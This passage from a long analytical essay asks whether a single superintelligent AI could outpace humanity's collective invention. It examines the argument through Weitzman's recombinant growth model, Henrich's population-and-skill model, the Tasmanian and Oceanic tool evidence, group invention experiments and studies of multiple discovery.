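| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The number of new pairs seems to change little for several rounds, and then it grows very quickly. In round 5, the United States could test every new pair with less than a tenth of its 2020 output of $21 trillion. In round 6, it could test only about one in seven with its entire output. From then on, more ideas to combine don't help, because people already have more than they can test.

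### Weitzman's model

The economist Martin Weitzman turned this into a theory of economic growth. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), he compares invention to the work of an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. His model has four steps, given here in the notation of *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010).

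1. Let *A*(*t*) be the number of useful ideas at time *t*, and *C*(*A*) the number of combinations they allow, which for pairs is *A*(*A* − 1)/2. The candidates that have just become possible are *H* = *C*(*A*(*t*)) − *C*(*A*(*t* − 1)).
2. If a fraction *π* of the candidates turns out to be useful, the stock of ideas grows by Δ*A* = *πH*. With a fixed *π*, growth keeps accelerating, as in the table.
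3. Testing takes resources, *J*. The chance of success now depends on how much people spend on each candidate, so Δ*A* = *H* × *π*(*J*/*H*). If they spend nothing, the chance is zero. It rises with spending, but each further dollar adds less.
4. Candidates multiply faster than resources, so *J*/*H* shrinks towards zero. For such small amounts the chance of success is nearly proportional to spending, with a slope written *π*′(0). Then Δ*A* ≈ *H* × *π*′(0) × *J*/*H* = *π*′(0) × *J*.

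*H* cancels out, so the long-run number of new ideas depends on the resources spent on testing and the number of useful ideas each unit of resources yields. In the essay's example, a test costs a million dollars and one in a hundred succeeds, so the yield is one idea per hundred million dollars. An economy that spent $21 trillion on tests would gain 210,000 ideas a year, whether there were 153 million untested pairs or 153 billion.

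If people put a constant share of output into research, the economy eventually grows at a constant rate instead of exploding. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, let that share vary, with a regulator setting it to make households as well off as possible over time. Their model also produces steady long-run growth, but only if research is productive enough and the economy starts with enough capital. Otherwise the economy stagnates, even though many ideas remain untested. Weitzman concludes that people's ability to process potential ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth more than their ability to think of new ones.

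### What a better chooser would gain

This result fits the 2015 commenter's model poorly. In Weitzman's model, there are already more candidates than people have the capacity to test, so if members of a network mainly supplied each other with ideas to combine, one more brilliant member would contribute little. But choosing candidates well reduces the number of tests needed. Edison tried thousands of filaments because he couldn't predict which would last. Someone who could have narrowed the list to ten would have saved him most of the work.

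Suppose a superintelligence picks candidates so well that one in ten succeeds instead of one in a hundred. It then gets ten times as many successful ideas from the same budget. If every candidate it picked succeeded, it would get a hundred times as many, and after that it could improve only by testing faster or more cheaply. The third premise requires this kind of limit on one member's contribution, but the limit is high, and it is higher where success is rarer. If only one candidate in a million works, perfect judgement could increase the number of successes by a factor of a million.

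Whether the AI then advances much faster than everyone else depends on how much of the world's research budget it controls. If it controls one per cent and is ten times as productive as everyone else, total output rises by only 9 per cent, whereas controlling the whole budget would raise output tenfold. The commenter's conclusion would hold in the first case, but investors who noticed the AI's higher productivity would have a strong reason to move their money to it.

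A defender of the commenter could reply that choosing is collective too. Twenty-odd people made light bulbs before Edison, buyers ignored most of them, and nobody had to know in advance which would succeed. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a working paper by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman (2019) that models invention as random tinkering in which people merely notice when something useful results. The model produces a long period of slow progress followed by a sudden acceleration, without requiring gifted individuals.

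Random trial with many participants works, but it uses a lot of resources, and a better judge should need fewer trials wherever success is at all predictable. How much ability helps therefore depends on how predictable success is. If nobody can tell a good combination from a bad one without trying both, every mind needs the same hundred tests per success, and the number of laboratories matters much more than the ability of the people in them. The third premise would then be close to right. But if much of the failure comes from not knowing enough or not thinking hard enough, ability matters a great deal.

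The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that much of the choosing among combinations happens before any test. He compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have already passed an earlier examination, and wrote that useless combinations never even came to his mind. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), the economist Charles Jones builds something like this into a rival to Weitzman's model. He asks what became of the insight that combinatorics should matter for growth, and gives it a larger role than Weitzman did.

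In the essay's account of his model, ideas differ in how productive they are, and improvements get harder to find. The essay illustrates this with a bell curve of productivity. When the best known method is average, half of new combinations are better. When it is one standard deviation above average, about one in six is better, and at five standard deviations, fewer than one in three million. The number of combinations grows fast enough to offset this and keep growth steady, but only if researchers can sort through them for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If they had to pay to examine each one, progress would slow. In such a world, good judgement becomes more valuable as technology advances, because researchers without it would have to pay for millions of failures.

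Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) doubt that AI can keep speeding up innovation forever. If combinations can be of any size, 266 ideas already allow about 10⁸⁰ of them, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could search them all, but no inventor has ever worked that way, and a machine that chooses better than people do would not have to either. The economists accept that AI could speed up innovation for a while in fields that have grown too large for human minds. Their doubt is about the very long run, whereas a takeoff takes decades at most.

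A newer simulation also supports the view that selection matters. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, argue that earlier models made endless growth too easy, because a society needed only some chance of producing new techniques and keeping the good ones. In their model, one string of zeros and ones represents everything a society can do, and another represents its needs and problems. The more closely the two strings match, the more resources the society has for changing either one. Longer strings can bring in more resources, but they are harder to match and take more resources to maintain.

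In the great majority of cases, societies ran out of resources and stopped changing. Growth continued only where selection on both strings was strong enough that societies kept mainly the changes that improved the match, and where enough random change remained to keep disturbing it. The model contains no individuals, so it can't show whether one mind or a million should do the selecting. It does suggest that a society has to choose both its problems and its solutions well. An AI that was excellent at solving the problems people gave it might still depend on people to choose good ones.

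### Do language models only recombine?

Critics often say that language models can only rearrange what people have already written, because they learn from existing text. Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, agrees but says this misses the point, because people do the same, and new ideas arise from recombining old ones. He has a commercial interest here, as chief science adviser to Electric Twin, an AI company whose product the article recommends, but his reply follows directly from what he and Henrich argued ten years earlier. Anyone who accepts the first premise, including the 2015 commenter, has to give up this objection to AI.

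The reply is weaker for inventions that begin with an observation. A model that only reads would not have found Fleming's mould, though one that controls laboratory equipment might. The reply also doesn't show that models recombine ideas well, since even a program that paired patent codes at random could produce new combinations. Muthukrishna advises companies to use AI to widen the range of ideas they consider and to let people make the final judgement. On Weitzman's account, that judgement is the scarce part of the work. If people have to keep making it, AI will mostly add to the number of untested ideas.

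How long it takes to learn whether a new combination works depends partly on the field. Teng, an economist at Yale, gives two examples of modern recombination. Programmers build applications out of reusable libraries, and chemists look for drugs by systematically varying and recombining known structures. A machine can propose candidates in both fields. It can also test a new program within seconds, but testing a drug in patients takes years. In programming, and in those parts of mathematics where software can check a proof, a model can therefore do much of the selecting itself. In medicine it has to wait for trial results, and it helps mainly by proposing fewer drugs that fail.

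Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) report that work is much more likely to have a high impact if it rests mostly on conventional combinations and adds a few rare ones. This may be partly because impact depends on what others take up, and readers find familiar work easier to use. Language models should find the conventional part easy, since they learn by predicting what usually comes next. Their ability to handle the rare part is harder to assess, because they can easily produce unusual combinations, but it is difficult to tell which ones are worth testing. A fair measure would have models and human specialists choose candidates from the same list before anyone knew the results, and then compare how many of each side's choices worked.

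## How the size and connections of a group affect what it can invent

Recombining ideas does not by itself require a network, so the argument needs a second premise, that larger and better-connected networks invent more. Henrich and Muthukrishna's idea of the collective brain depends on this premise. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) lists "collective brain" alongside "the wisdom of the crowd", "the wisdom of the hive" and several other terms for groups that achieve much more together than any member could alone.

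A collective brain, unlike a crowd guessing the weight of an ox, has knowledge that outlives its members. Whiten and colleagues describe an experiment with homing pigeons that shows how small such a group can be. Two birds flew home together many times. The experimenters then replaced one of them with a bird that didn't know the route, and after more flights they replaced the more experienced bird of the new pair. As they kept doing this, the routes became more direct, even though the later birds had never flown with the first pair. Two members at a time were enough for knowledge to build up, so the question is how much more a larger group would gain.

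### How skill grows in Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed the model at the centre of the later debate. It has *N* learners, each of whom tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most of them end up worse than this expert, but a few end up better through luck or experiment. Two more numbers describe the copying:

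- *α* (alpha) is the loss in copying, or how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill.
- *β* (beta) is the spread of the results, or how much learners who copy the same expert differ from one another.

Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. The tail raises the average above the peak by 0.577*β*. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then follows in four steps.

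1. Let *m* be the peak of the curve, the most common level of skill in the present generation. The average is *m* + 0.577*β*.
2. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. The expected skill of the best of *N* is *m* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best learner is therefore *β* ln *N* above the average.
3. The next generation copies this learner. Its peak lies *α* below the new expert, and its average lies *α* − 0.577*β* below.
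4. Average skill, which Henrich writes as *z̄*, changes by the expert's lead minus the shortfall: Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill rises if this sum is positive, which requires more than *N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577) learners. A smaller group gradually loses the skill even though everyone in it copies its most skilled member.

For example, if *α* is 7 and *β* is 1, the critical size is about 616. In a group of that size, the best learner is 6.42 units above the average, and the next generation's average is 6.42 units below that learner, so average skill stays the same. The table shows how much skill such a group would gain per generation from various changes.

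| Change to a group of 616 learners | Gain per generation |
|---|---|
| Twice as many learners | 0.69 |
| Ten times as many learners | 2.30 |
| Results spread 10% more widely | 0.70 |
| Copying loss 10% smaller | 0.70 |
| Copying loss halved | 3.50 |
| Results spread twice as widely | 7.00 |

A 10 per cent improvement in how people learn has the same effect as doubling the population. To match the last row by size alone, the group would need about 675,000 learners. The model uses the logarithm of the population but uses *α* and *β* directly. Better learning therefore has even more effect than larger numbers in this model, which people often cite for the power of large groups.

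Those changes to *α* and *β* apply to everybody in the group, but the 2015 commenter's claim is about one exceptional member. To test that claim in the model, suppose a newcomer joins the 616 learners with a skill 20 units above their average. Everyone copies the newcomer, and the next generation's average rises by 13.6 units. Doubling the population would take about twenty generations to produce the same gain. This contradicts the third premise, that one member's ability adds little. However, the model favors the newcomer by keeping *α* fixed, when people would probably find it harder to copy someone so far ahead of them. If nobody could follow the newcomer's methods, the gain would not pass to the next generation.

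*N* is really the number of attempts, which equals the number of learners because each makes one attempt per generation. A larger *N* helps because the best of many attempts is better than the best of a few. One learner who made 616 independent attempts and could tell which was best would do as well as 616 learners. That is unrealistic for a person who needs years to learn a craft, but less so for software.

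If *α* is zero, even a lone learner improves by 0.577*β* each generation under the formula. This happens only because the curve is lopsided. The most common result is as good as the original, and the long upper tail lifts the average above it. In Henrich's terms, perfect copying also requires *β* to be zero, and then nothing changes. In an appendix, he tried the logistic distribution, which is symmetrical. Under his formula for that case, a lone learner with no copying loss makes no progress on average.

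The shape of the curve matters for large groups too. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the model needs unrealistic values of *α* and *β*. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) replied with the example of an archery grandmaster who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. In this example *α* is 120 and *β* is 20, and Henrich asked whether this seemed implausible. By his formula, the best of the 1,000 students would score about 180, surpassing the grandmaster. The best in a class of ten would score only about 88. The school needs about 227 students per class to maintain its standard.

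But a student who scores 180 when most score about 30 is extraordinary, and such a student is likely only because the Gumbel curve has a long tail. If the scores followed an ordinary bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, the best of 1,000 students would score about 125. The school would then decline unless it had tens of thousands of students. So Read's objection has some force. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reruns the model with a bell curve and still finds that smaller populations sustain simpler skills, but a fall in population does somewhat less damage than in Henrich's version because extreme results are rarer.

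### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich devised the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago across a land bridge, which the sea covered between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there and had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians' ancestors had used bone tools, but these gradually became rarer and vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but by 4,000 years ago there was one for every fifteen.

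Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. The model can explain why some skills improved while others declined, because some are harder to copy. Henrich's upper estimate for Tasmania is 1,000 learners, excluding children and assuming that men and women learned different skills. Suppose isolation had reduced the pool to that size from 4,000. The larger pool could sustain skills with an *α* of up to 8.9 times *β*, and the smaller one only up to 7.5 times. Skills between these limits would decline, while easier ones would keep improving, but more slowly. This range is narrow, given that the pool would have lost three quarters of its learners. The model can explain losses as wide as those Henrich describes only if many of the lost skills were already close to the limit or the pool before isolation was much larger than 4,000.

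Some archaeologists have argued instead that the missing tools weren't worth the effort in Tasmania's harsh maritime climate. Henrich's best answer is to compare Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which has similar cold winds and lies further south. People there also hunted seals and birds, but with bows, nets and barbed spears, and they sewed their clothes. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

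Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, cite a critique by Vaesen and colleagues that questions both the assumptions of such models and the archaeological evidence. They also cite a review arguing that Tasmanian technology did not become simpler overall, because people lost simple bone tools but later made clothes, canoes and more complex stone tools. It is also uncertain whether Tasmanians gave up fishing, as Henrich believed, because the fish bones at early sites may have come from the stomachs of seals.

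Tasmania differed from the mainland in more than its population, so it cannot show on its own whether population size affects technology. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten groups that shared ancestors and fished in similar seas. The distances between islands made it possible to estimate how much contact the groups had. Kline and Boyd counted each group's tools for fishing and gathering shellfish, and the number of parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Larger populations had more tools, and their tools had more parts. This is a better test than Tasmania, but ten groups are still a small sample.

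Results from larger samples depend on how people get their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* finds that, across 40 small-scale societies that grow or raise food, population size accounts for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food seems to matter more. *Tool use as adaptation* describes evidence that groups in riskier environments in early North America had more specialised and elaborate tools. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers support this explanation and contradict Henrich's. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* also denies that the Tasmanian and Oceanic data support his model. According to a review quoted in *Expanding the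 causal menu*, more than two thirds of the tests of the population hypothesis do not support it.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that most of these tests count the wrong population. *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which can't be found by counting one band if it trades with its neighbours. In his reply to Read, Henrich scored hunter-gatherer groups by the number of parts in their most complex tools. Climate explained half of the variation in scores. Given its climate, Tasmania should have scored 27, but it scored 7. The Tiwi, who live on islands off northern Australia and apparently regarded the mainland as the land of the dead, scored 6 instead of about 15. The people of Groote Eylandt, who have the same climate as the Tiwi but kept in touch with the mainland, came close to their expected score.

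The Andaman Islanders fit the hypothesis less easily, because they also live on small islands yet scored well above what their climate predicted. Henrich suggested that they had contact with Asia, since a few Chinese, Japanese and Arab writers mention them, but he admitted that this was weak evidence. Anyone can rescue the hypothesis in this way, by assuming isolation wherever a small group has few tools and contact wherever it has many. A fair test has to measure contact independently, as Kline and Boyd tried to do.

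Contact between groups may be very hard to measure. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which an isolated group of 200 people had about 40 tools. When the group was connected to another of 400, from which no more than about one migrant arrived every 500 time steps, its toolkit grew to about 135 tools, as many as an isolated population of nearly 370 would have. About 55 of these were unique to the smaller group at any one time, so its toolkit was not just a copy of its neighbour's. An archaeologist would probably never detect such rare visits. That may explain why the field studies disagree, but it also means that negative results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

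Population size also matters much more in the simulation than in Henrich's logarithmic model. In an isolated population, the number of tools grows with the square of the population, so twice as many people have four times as many tools. This is because twice as many people invent twice as much, and the researchers assume that each tool is half as likely to disappear. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, an earlier model of contact between populations, the number of tools also grows much faster than logarithmically. These results are compatible with Henrich's because he measures how good people become at one skill, while the other models count tools, and a larger population can invent many more tools while improving each one only slowly.

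In Ben-Oren's model, one member who invented as much as 200 ordinary people would double the toolkit of a group of 200, from 40 tools to 80. Adding 200 ordinary people instead would quadruple it to 160, because they would also keep tools from being lost. This gives the commenter a mechanism that the original argument lacks, since a lone genius does not preserve tools as a crowd does. But it helps the commenter's case only where knowledge is stored in people's heads. Written records already prevent much of this loss, and a machine that stored its inventions reliably would need nobody else to remember them.

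### Three hundred students building totem poles

Field studies cannot vary people's ability separately from the group they belong to, but Derex and Boyd did so in an experiment (*The foundations of the human cultural niche*, 2015). They had 300 students at Arizona State University play a computer game for 45 minutes. Players started with six materials and could put up to four items at a time into a workshop, which allowed 209 different combinations. Most combinations did nothing, but some produced a new item, such as a string or a stone tool, which players could then use in further combinations. Four new items raised the number of possible combinations to 1,000. A player needed at least eight inventions to cut logs and build a totem pole, which earned more points the more inventions had gone into it.

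Sixty students played alone. The others played in groups, where they could look at each other's inventions but not talk. In most groups they could also see the recipe for each invention. For comparison, Derex and Boyd programmed bots that combined items at random, and gave each bot 188 different attempts, the average number the human players made.

| Players | Built a totem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
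| One bot | 0% | 51 |
| Six bots sharing inventions | 0.004% | 99 |
| One person | 18% | 181 |
| Six people, inventions visible but not recipes | 65% | 654 |
| Three people, recipes visible | 70% | 774 |
| Six people in changing pairs, recipes visible | 100% | 1,275 |
| Six people, everyone's recipes visible | 87% | 1,461 |

People in fully connected groups of six scored about eight times as much as people playing alone, which strongly supports the second premise. The quality of the connection also mattered, as players' average score fell by more than half when they could see what others had made but not how they had made it.

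Yet one person working alone scored nearly twice as much as a group of six bots, although the bots made six times as many distinct attempts. The bots searched blindly, while people guessed from what they knew about sticks and stones. Working in a group nearly doubled the bots' score but multiplied the people's by eight. People scored three and a half times as much as bots when working alone, and almost fifteen times as much in groups. Ability and group work therefore each increased the benefit of the other. If each had multiplied the score by a fixed factor, groups of people would have scored about 350 instead of 1,461.

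The exact size of this effect depends on the scoring. Each invention earned 15 points, but a totem could add from 50 to 7,410, so a group that got just beyond the eight inventions it needed could earn far more than one that just missed them. Derex and Boyd also expect people to have a smaller advantage over bots in a task where everyday knowledge is less useful, such as building a kayak.

The experiment's most important limitation for the question of a single superintelligence is that it did not give lone players and groups the same total time. The groups of six had six times as many hours of human effort as the lone players, so the experiment does not show that six people outperform one person who has six times as long or thinks six times as fast. Lone players also had room for improvement. About half of people's attempts were repeats, mostly because they had forgotten what they had already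 tried. The best lone player scored 1,250, and nobody in the groups of three did better, so ability varied enough for one person to make up for the lack of two companions. However, most people in the groups of six matched or exceeded that score.

We know that groups gain more when all their members are able. But the people and bots never played together, so we don't know what one able member adds to a group of weak ones. A person with five bots would have learned little from them, but the bots could have used every invention the person made.

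The players' first guesses suggest that variety grows more slowly than the number of people. The 60 lone players had 209 combinations to choose from on their first attempt, but they tried only 20 different ones between them, and none worked. People with similar ideas about sticks and stones try the same combinations. Even so, about five out of six players in groups found at least one item before anyone else in their group.

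### When more company does not help

Fay and colleagues ran an experiment with 543 students in Western Australia, in which larger groups built worse paper planes. Some students formed chains of eight generations. Each person in a chain looked at one, two or four planes from the previous generation, depending on the condition, and then built one. Other students worked alone and built eight planes in a row. The researchers gave people the same average time to look at each plane, so those in larger groups did not have to hurry.

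Over the eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres among people who saw one earlier plane and by 1.38 metres among people working alone. It did not clearly improve among people who saw two or four planes, though these groups produced more varied planes and had better ones to copy. People in every condition tended to copy the planes that flew furthest, but the more planes they saw, the less accurately they copied. The researchers suspect that people could not keep that much in mind, as working memory holds about four pieces of information. In Henrich's terms, *α* rose along with *N* and cancelled the benefit of a larger *N*.

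This experiment deliberately removed one of the main advantages of a large group. In Henrich's model everyone copies only the best person, and in real life people often choose whom to watch, but Fay's participants had to look at every plane. The comparison with people working alone is also uneven, because they built eight planes each and everyone else built only one. When a critic raised selective copying, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Reply to Martens* that they had not concluded that larger populations never help, only that other conditions may be necessary.

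One such condition is that members can handle what the group offers them, so the benefits of being in a group again depend on individual ability. A learner with a better memory would have found four planes more useful than one. The result is therefore a poor guide to groups whose members can accurately take in thousands of examples, and it doesn't support the idea that a network makes its members' abilities unimportant.

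Too much contact can also reduce variety. In a simulation of people who pick up skills from their neighbours, Smolla and Akçay (2019), in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, found that dense networks end up with a few skills that everyone does very well, while sparse ones keep many skills at a lower level. Suppose there are 100 skills and everyone has one at random. The chance that at least two neighbours have the same skill is 14 per cent among six neighbours and 87 per cent among twenty. People learn a skill more easily if they see it often, so in a dense network common skills become more common and rare ones die out. This helps people master known techniques but hinders recombination, which needs a variety of skills.

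This is one reason to expect partly connected groups to invent more than fully connected ones. Derex and Boyd tested the idea by letting six players see only one partner's work at a time and changing the pairs every three minutes. All of these players built a totem, compared with 87 per cent of those who could see everyone. They took this as a sign that partial connection speeds up invention. But the partly connected players' average score was slightly lower, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the players lost little by having fewer connections.

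In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) simulated a wider range of networks. Their agents could develop two separate lines of products and had to combine advanced products from both to make the most valuable one. Fully connected groups took on average 65 per cent longer to do this than randomly wired groups of the same size, because one line could spread to everybody before anyone had developed the other. Larger populations needed about 40 per cent less time than smaller ones.

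Beyond that, no network shape was best in every condition. When agents broadcast their discoveries to all their contacts, multilevel networks came last in seven of the eleven combinations of size and connectivity, although some anthropologists had expected them to do best. These networks have small groups within larger ones, as hunter-gatherer societies do. Structured networks could help agents combine the two lines, but they also slowed the spread of the result and made it more likely to disappear. Much of the variation between runs was due to chance. An organisation that copies the shape of a successful network therefore can't expect the same results with a different number of people or a different way of sharing ideas.

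The size of the whole population may matter least. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that learners in Henrich's model can observe everyone, so *N* is both the size of the population and the number of people each learner can choose to copy. When Baldini separated the two and gave learners a realistically small number of contacts, population size had little effect on skill under a wide range of conditions. The number of contacts and the accuracy of copying usually mattered more. A villager can watch perhaps a few dozen people at work, and belonging to a nation of millions does not change that by itself. A machine that can study the recorded work of millions can learn from far more people than any human member of the same network can, so on Baldini's account it would gain more from the network than they do.

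## Inventions made by several people at once

Multiple discovery is when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. It is the nearest substitute for rerunning history with one inventor missing. If a rival was about to produce the telephone anyway, Alexander Graham Bell made little difference to when the world got it. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that an innovation doesn't require a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular neuron. Cases of multiple discovery therefore seem to support the third premise, that any one member's ability adds little to what the network invents.

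### Darwin and Wallace

In 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace lay ill with fever in the Malay Archipelago. As Russell and Muthukrishna tell the story, between bouts he remembered what Thomas Malthus had written about the forces that keep populations from growing. He realised that the fittest would survive in every generation and that this would gradually improve the species. He wrote up the idea and posted it to Charles Darwin, who had been working on the same theory for twenty years.

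Darwin and Wallace had drawn on much the same ideas and observations. Darwin read Malthus in 1838, two years after returning from a voyage that included the Galápagos Islands. Wallace had also read Malthus, as well as Robert Chambers, who claimed in a popular 1844 book that species change but gave no convincing mechanism. Both men had travelled through groups of islands, where neighbouring islands often have similar but distinct species.

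Muthukrishna concludes that we would have discovered evolution through Wallace even if Darwin had never been born. He is probably right about the central idea, but the delay could have been long. Wallace's essay came a year before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, but about twenty years after Darwin first had the idea. The discoveries look simultaneous only because Darwin had not published. Wallace's work was also not fully independent, since he had read Darwin's journal of the Beagle voyage. And Wallace had written only a short essay, while Darwin had gathered two decades of evidence that could persuade other biologists.

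### The telephone

Bell filed his patent application on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray filed a description of his own telephone at the same office. Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, describes Bell's device as a combination of three parts, each of which somebody else had made or was working on:

- **The transmitter** turns sound into an electrical signal. Philipp Reis built one in 1860, apparently without Bell or Gray knowing of it.
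- **The fluctuating current** carries the signal. Bell varied its strength to follow the voice. Thomas Edison tried the same thing before taking a different approach.
- **The receiver** turns the signal back into sound. Hermann von Helmholtz had built an apparatus that produced vowel sounds artificially, and Bell testified that hearing about it had led him to try similar experiments.

Gray's receiver worked better than Bell's, according to Lemley, and Bell didn't get his telephone to work until March, after he had filed for the patent. The US Supreme Court decided for Bell in 1888, but three of the seven justices thought another man, Daniel Drawbaugh, had invented the telephone first.

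Bell is a better example of a replaceable inventor than Darwin because his rivals were so close behind him. They were all extending the telegraph, and Bell called his invention an improvement in telegraphy. Lemley explains the close timing by the way inventions build on each other. The thirteenth step in a long process will probably come soon after the twelfth, whereas an isolated flash of genius could come at any time.

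### How often it happens

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published 148 cases of multiple discovery under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?" According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the discoverers in most of these cases succeeded within the same decade. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961. He also noticed that scholars had been arriving independently at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

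Merton thought that multiples were the rule and that singletons, discoveries made by only one person, were the exceptions that needed explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke reports that Merton argued singletons were forestalled multiples, in which other researchers gave up when they heard of the discovery. He took scientists' anxiety to be first as a sign that they expected rivals. His argument is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because even a lone discovery can be counted as a forestalled multiple.

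Lists like these leave out discoveries that only one person or group made. They show that people can have the same idea independently, but, as Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?*, they don't show how often it happens. To measure that, someone has to start with a set of discoveries and check whether anyone else made each one independently. Clancy collects several attempts to do this, and Brian Potter made another in his essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), using Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions.

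| Set of discoveries | Share that others also made |
|---|---|
| Research projects of academic scientists, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents, applications from 1996–2012 | at most about 0.02% |
| 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

The first figure comes from a survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent of whom said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy doubled this because their projects were presumably about half finished on average. The protein figure is more reliable, because teams submit their structures to a shared database before publication, which lets researchers see who was working on the same protein. The patent figure counts interferences, the proceedings in which the patent office decided which of two applicants had invented something first. It misses anyone who learned of a rival and then stopped work or didn't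 apply, so it probably understates how often people have the same idea.

In 2020, Bikard compiled a much longer list of twins with an algorithm that looks for pairs of papers often cited together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers. Many of the pairs appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. The algorithm can recognise a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. It therefore misses obscure work, and Clancy warns against dividing the number of pairs by the size of the database to get a rate. Bikard built the list to compare what happens to the same idea in different surroundings.

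Potter's figure is about fifteen times as high as the figures for scientific papers, probably because he looked only at inventions that became important. Promising problems attract more people. The protein group with the most submissions had almost fifty times as many as the median group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

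Clancy uses this to estimate how likely an idea is to go unpublished if its discoverer is lost. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it in any given year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, as it might be for an important idea, that falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of individuals, but many lesser ideas would develop differently or not at all.

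Mathematics during the Cold War fits this. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the country who might help. When contact with the Soviet Union improved, he found that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems and knew things that the whole American mathematical community had not worked out.

### Whether they invented the same thing

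The number of multiples depends on how broadly we describe each invention. Lemley writes that Edison merely found a better filament for a light bulb that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already patented. John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed this in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011). Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's invention led to lamps that lasted a hundred times as long and made electric lighting economic. A court found Sawyer and Man's patent invalid in 1889, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Howells and Katznelson say that nobody else made Edison's invention at the same time, but Potter counts Joseph Swan, who patented a lamp that year, as a simultaneous inventor.

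Their criticism is stronger in the case of the aeroplane. Lemley describes Glenn Curtiss as racing the Wright brothers to achieve powered flight. But the Wrights had been flying since 1903, and Curtiss first tried to enter the field in May 1906, when he offered to sell them motors. Lemley also counts inventions that many people improved step by step, whether or not any two of them took the same step. For example, the rival claimants to the laser had worked together at Columbia, and he accepts that the laser was not a true case of independent invention. Such cases are evidence that inventions build on earlier ones, but they don't show that somebody else would have taken the same step.

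Potter tried to deal with this by separating descriptions of an idea, serious attempts to build it, and successes or near-successes. Of his 190 inventions, 105 had a multiple of some kind, but only 72 had more than one success or near-success. He admits that many of these classifications were judgement calls, including whether to count Gray's telephone as an attempt or only a description. The stricter count is more relevant to takeoff because an idea on paper gives its owner little power. In 1926, Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor, 21 years before Bell Labs had a working one, but he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time.

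Some discoveries had no independent rival, even in rough form. Albert Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations that autumn, but he had started from Einstein's ideas, which Einstein had explained to him in lectures a few months earlier. The geometry that the theory uses dated from 1854, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws, and special relativity had been available for ten years. Few people could see how these fitted together. This is only one case, and choosing it for its fame is as selective as choosing the examples on lists of simultaneous discoveries, but it counts against the claim that exceptional ability never matters.

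### What chance would produce

People often take multiples as proof of the view described in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The psychologist Dean Simonton reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's list and argued that chance alone can produce the pattern. According to Kelly (2010), he found that the inventors were interchangeable, almost as if they had been picked at random.

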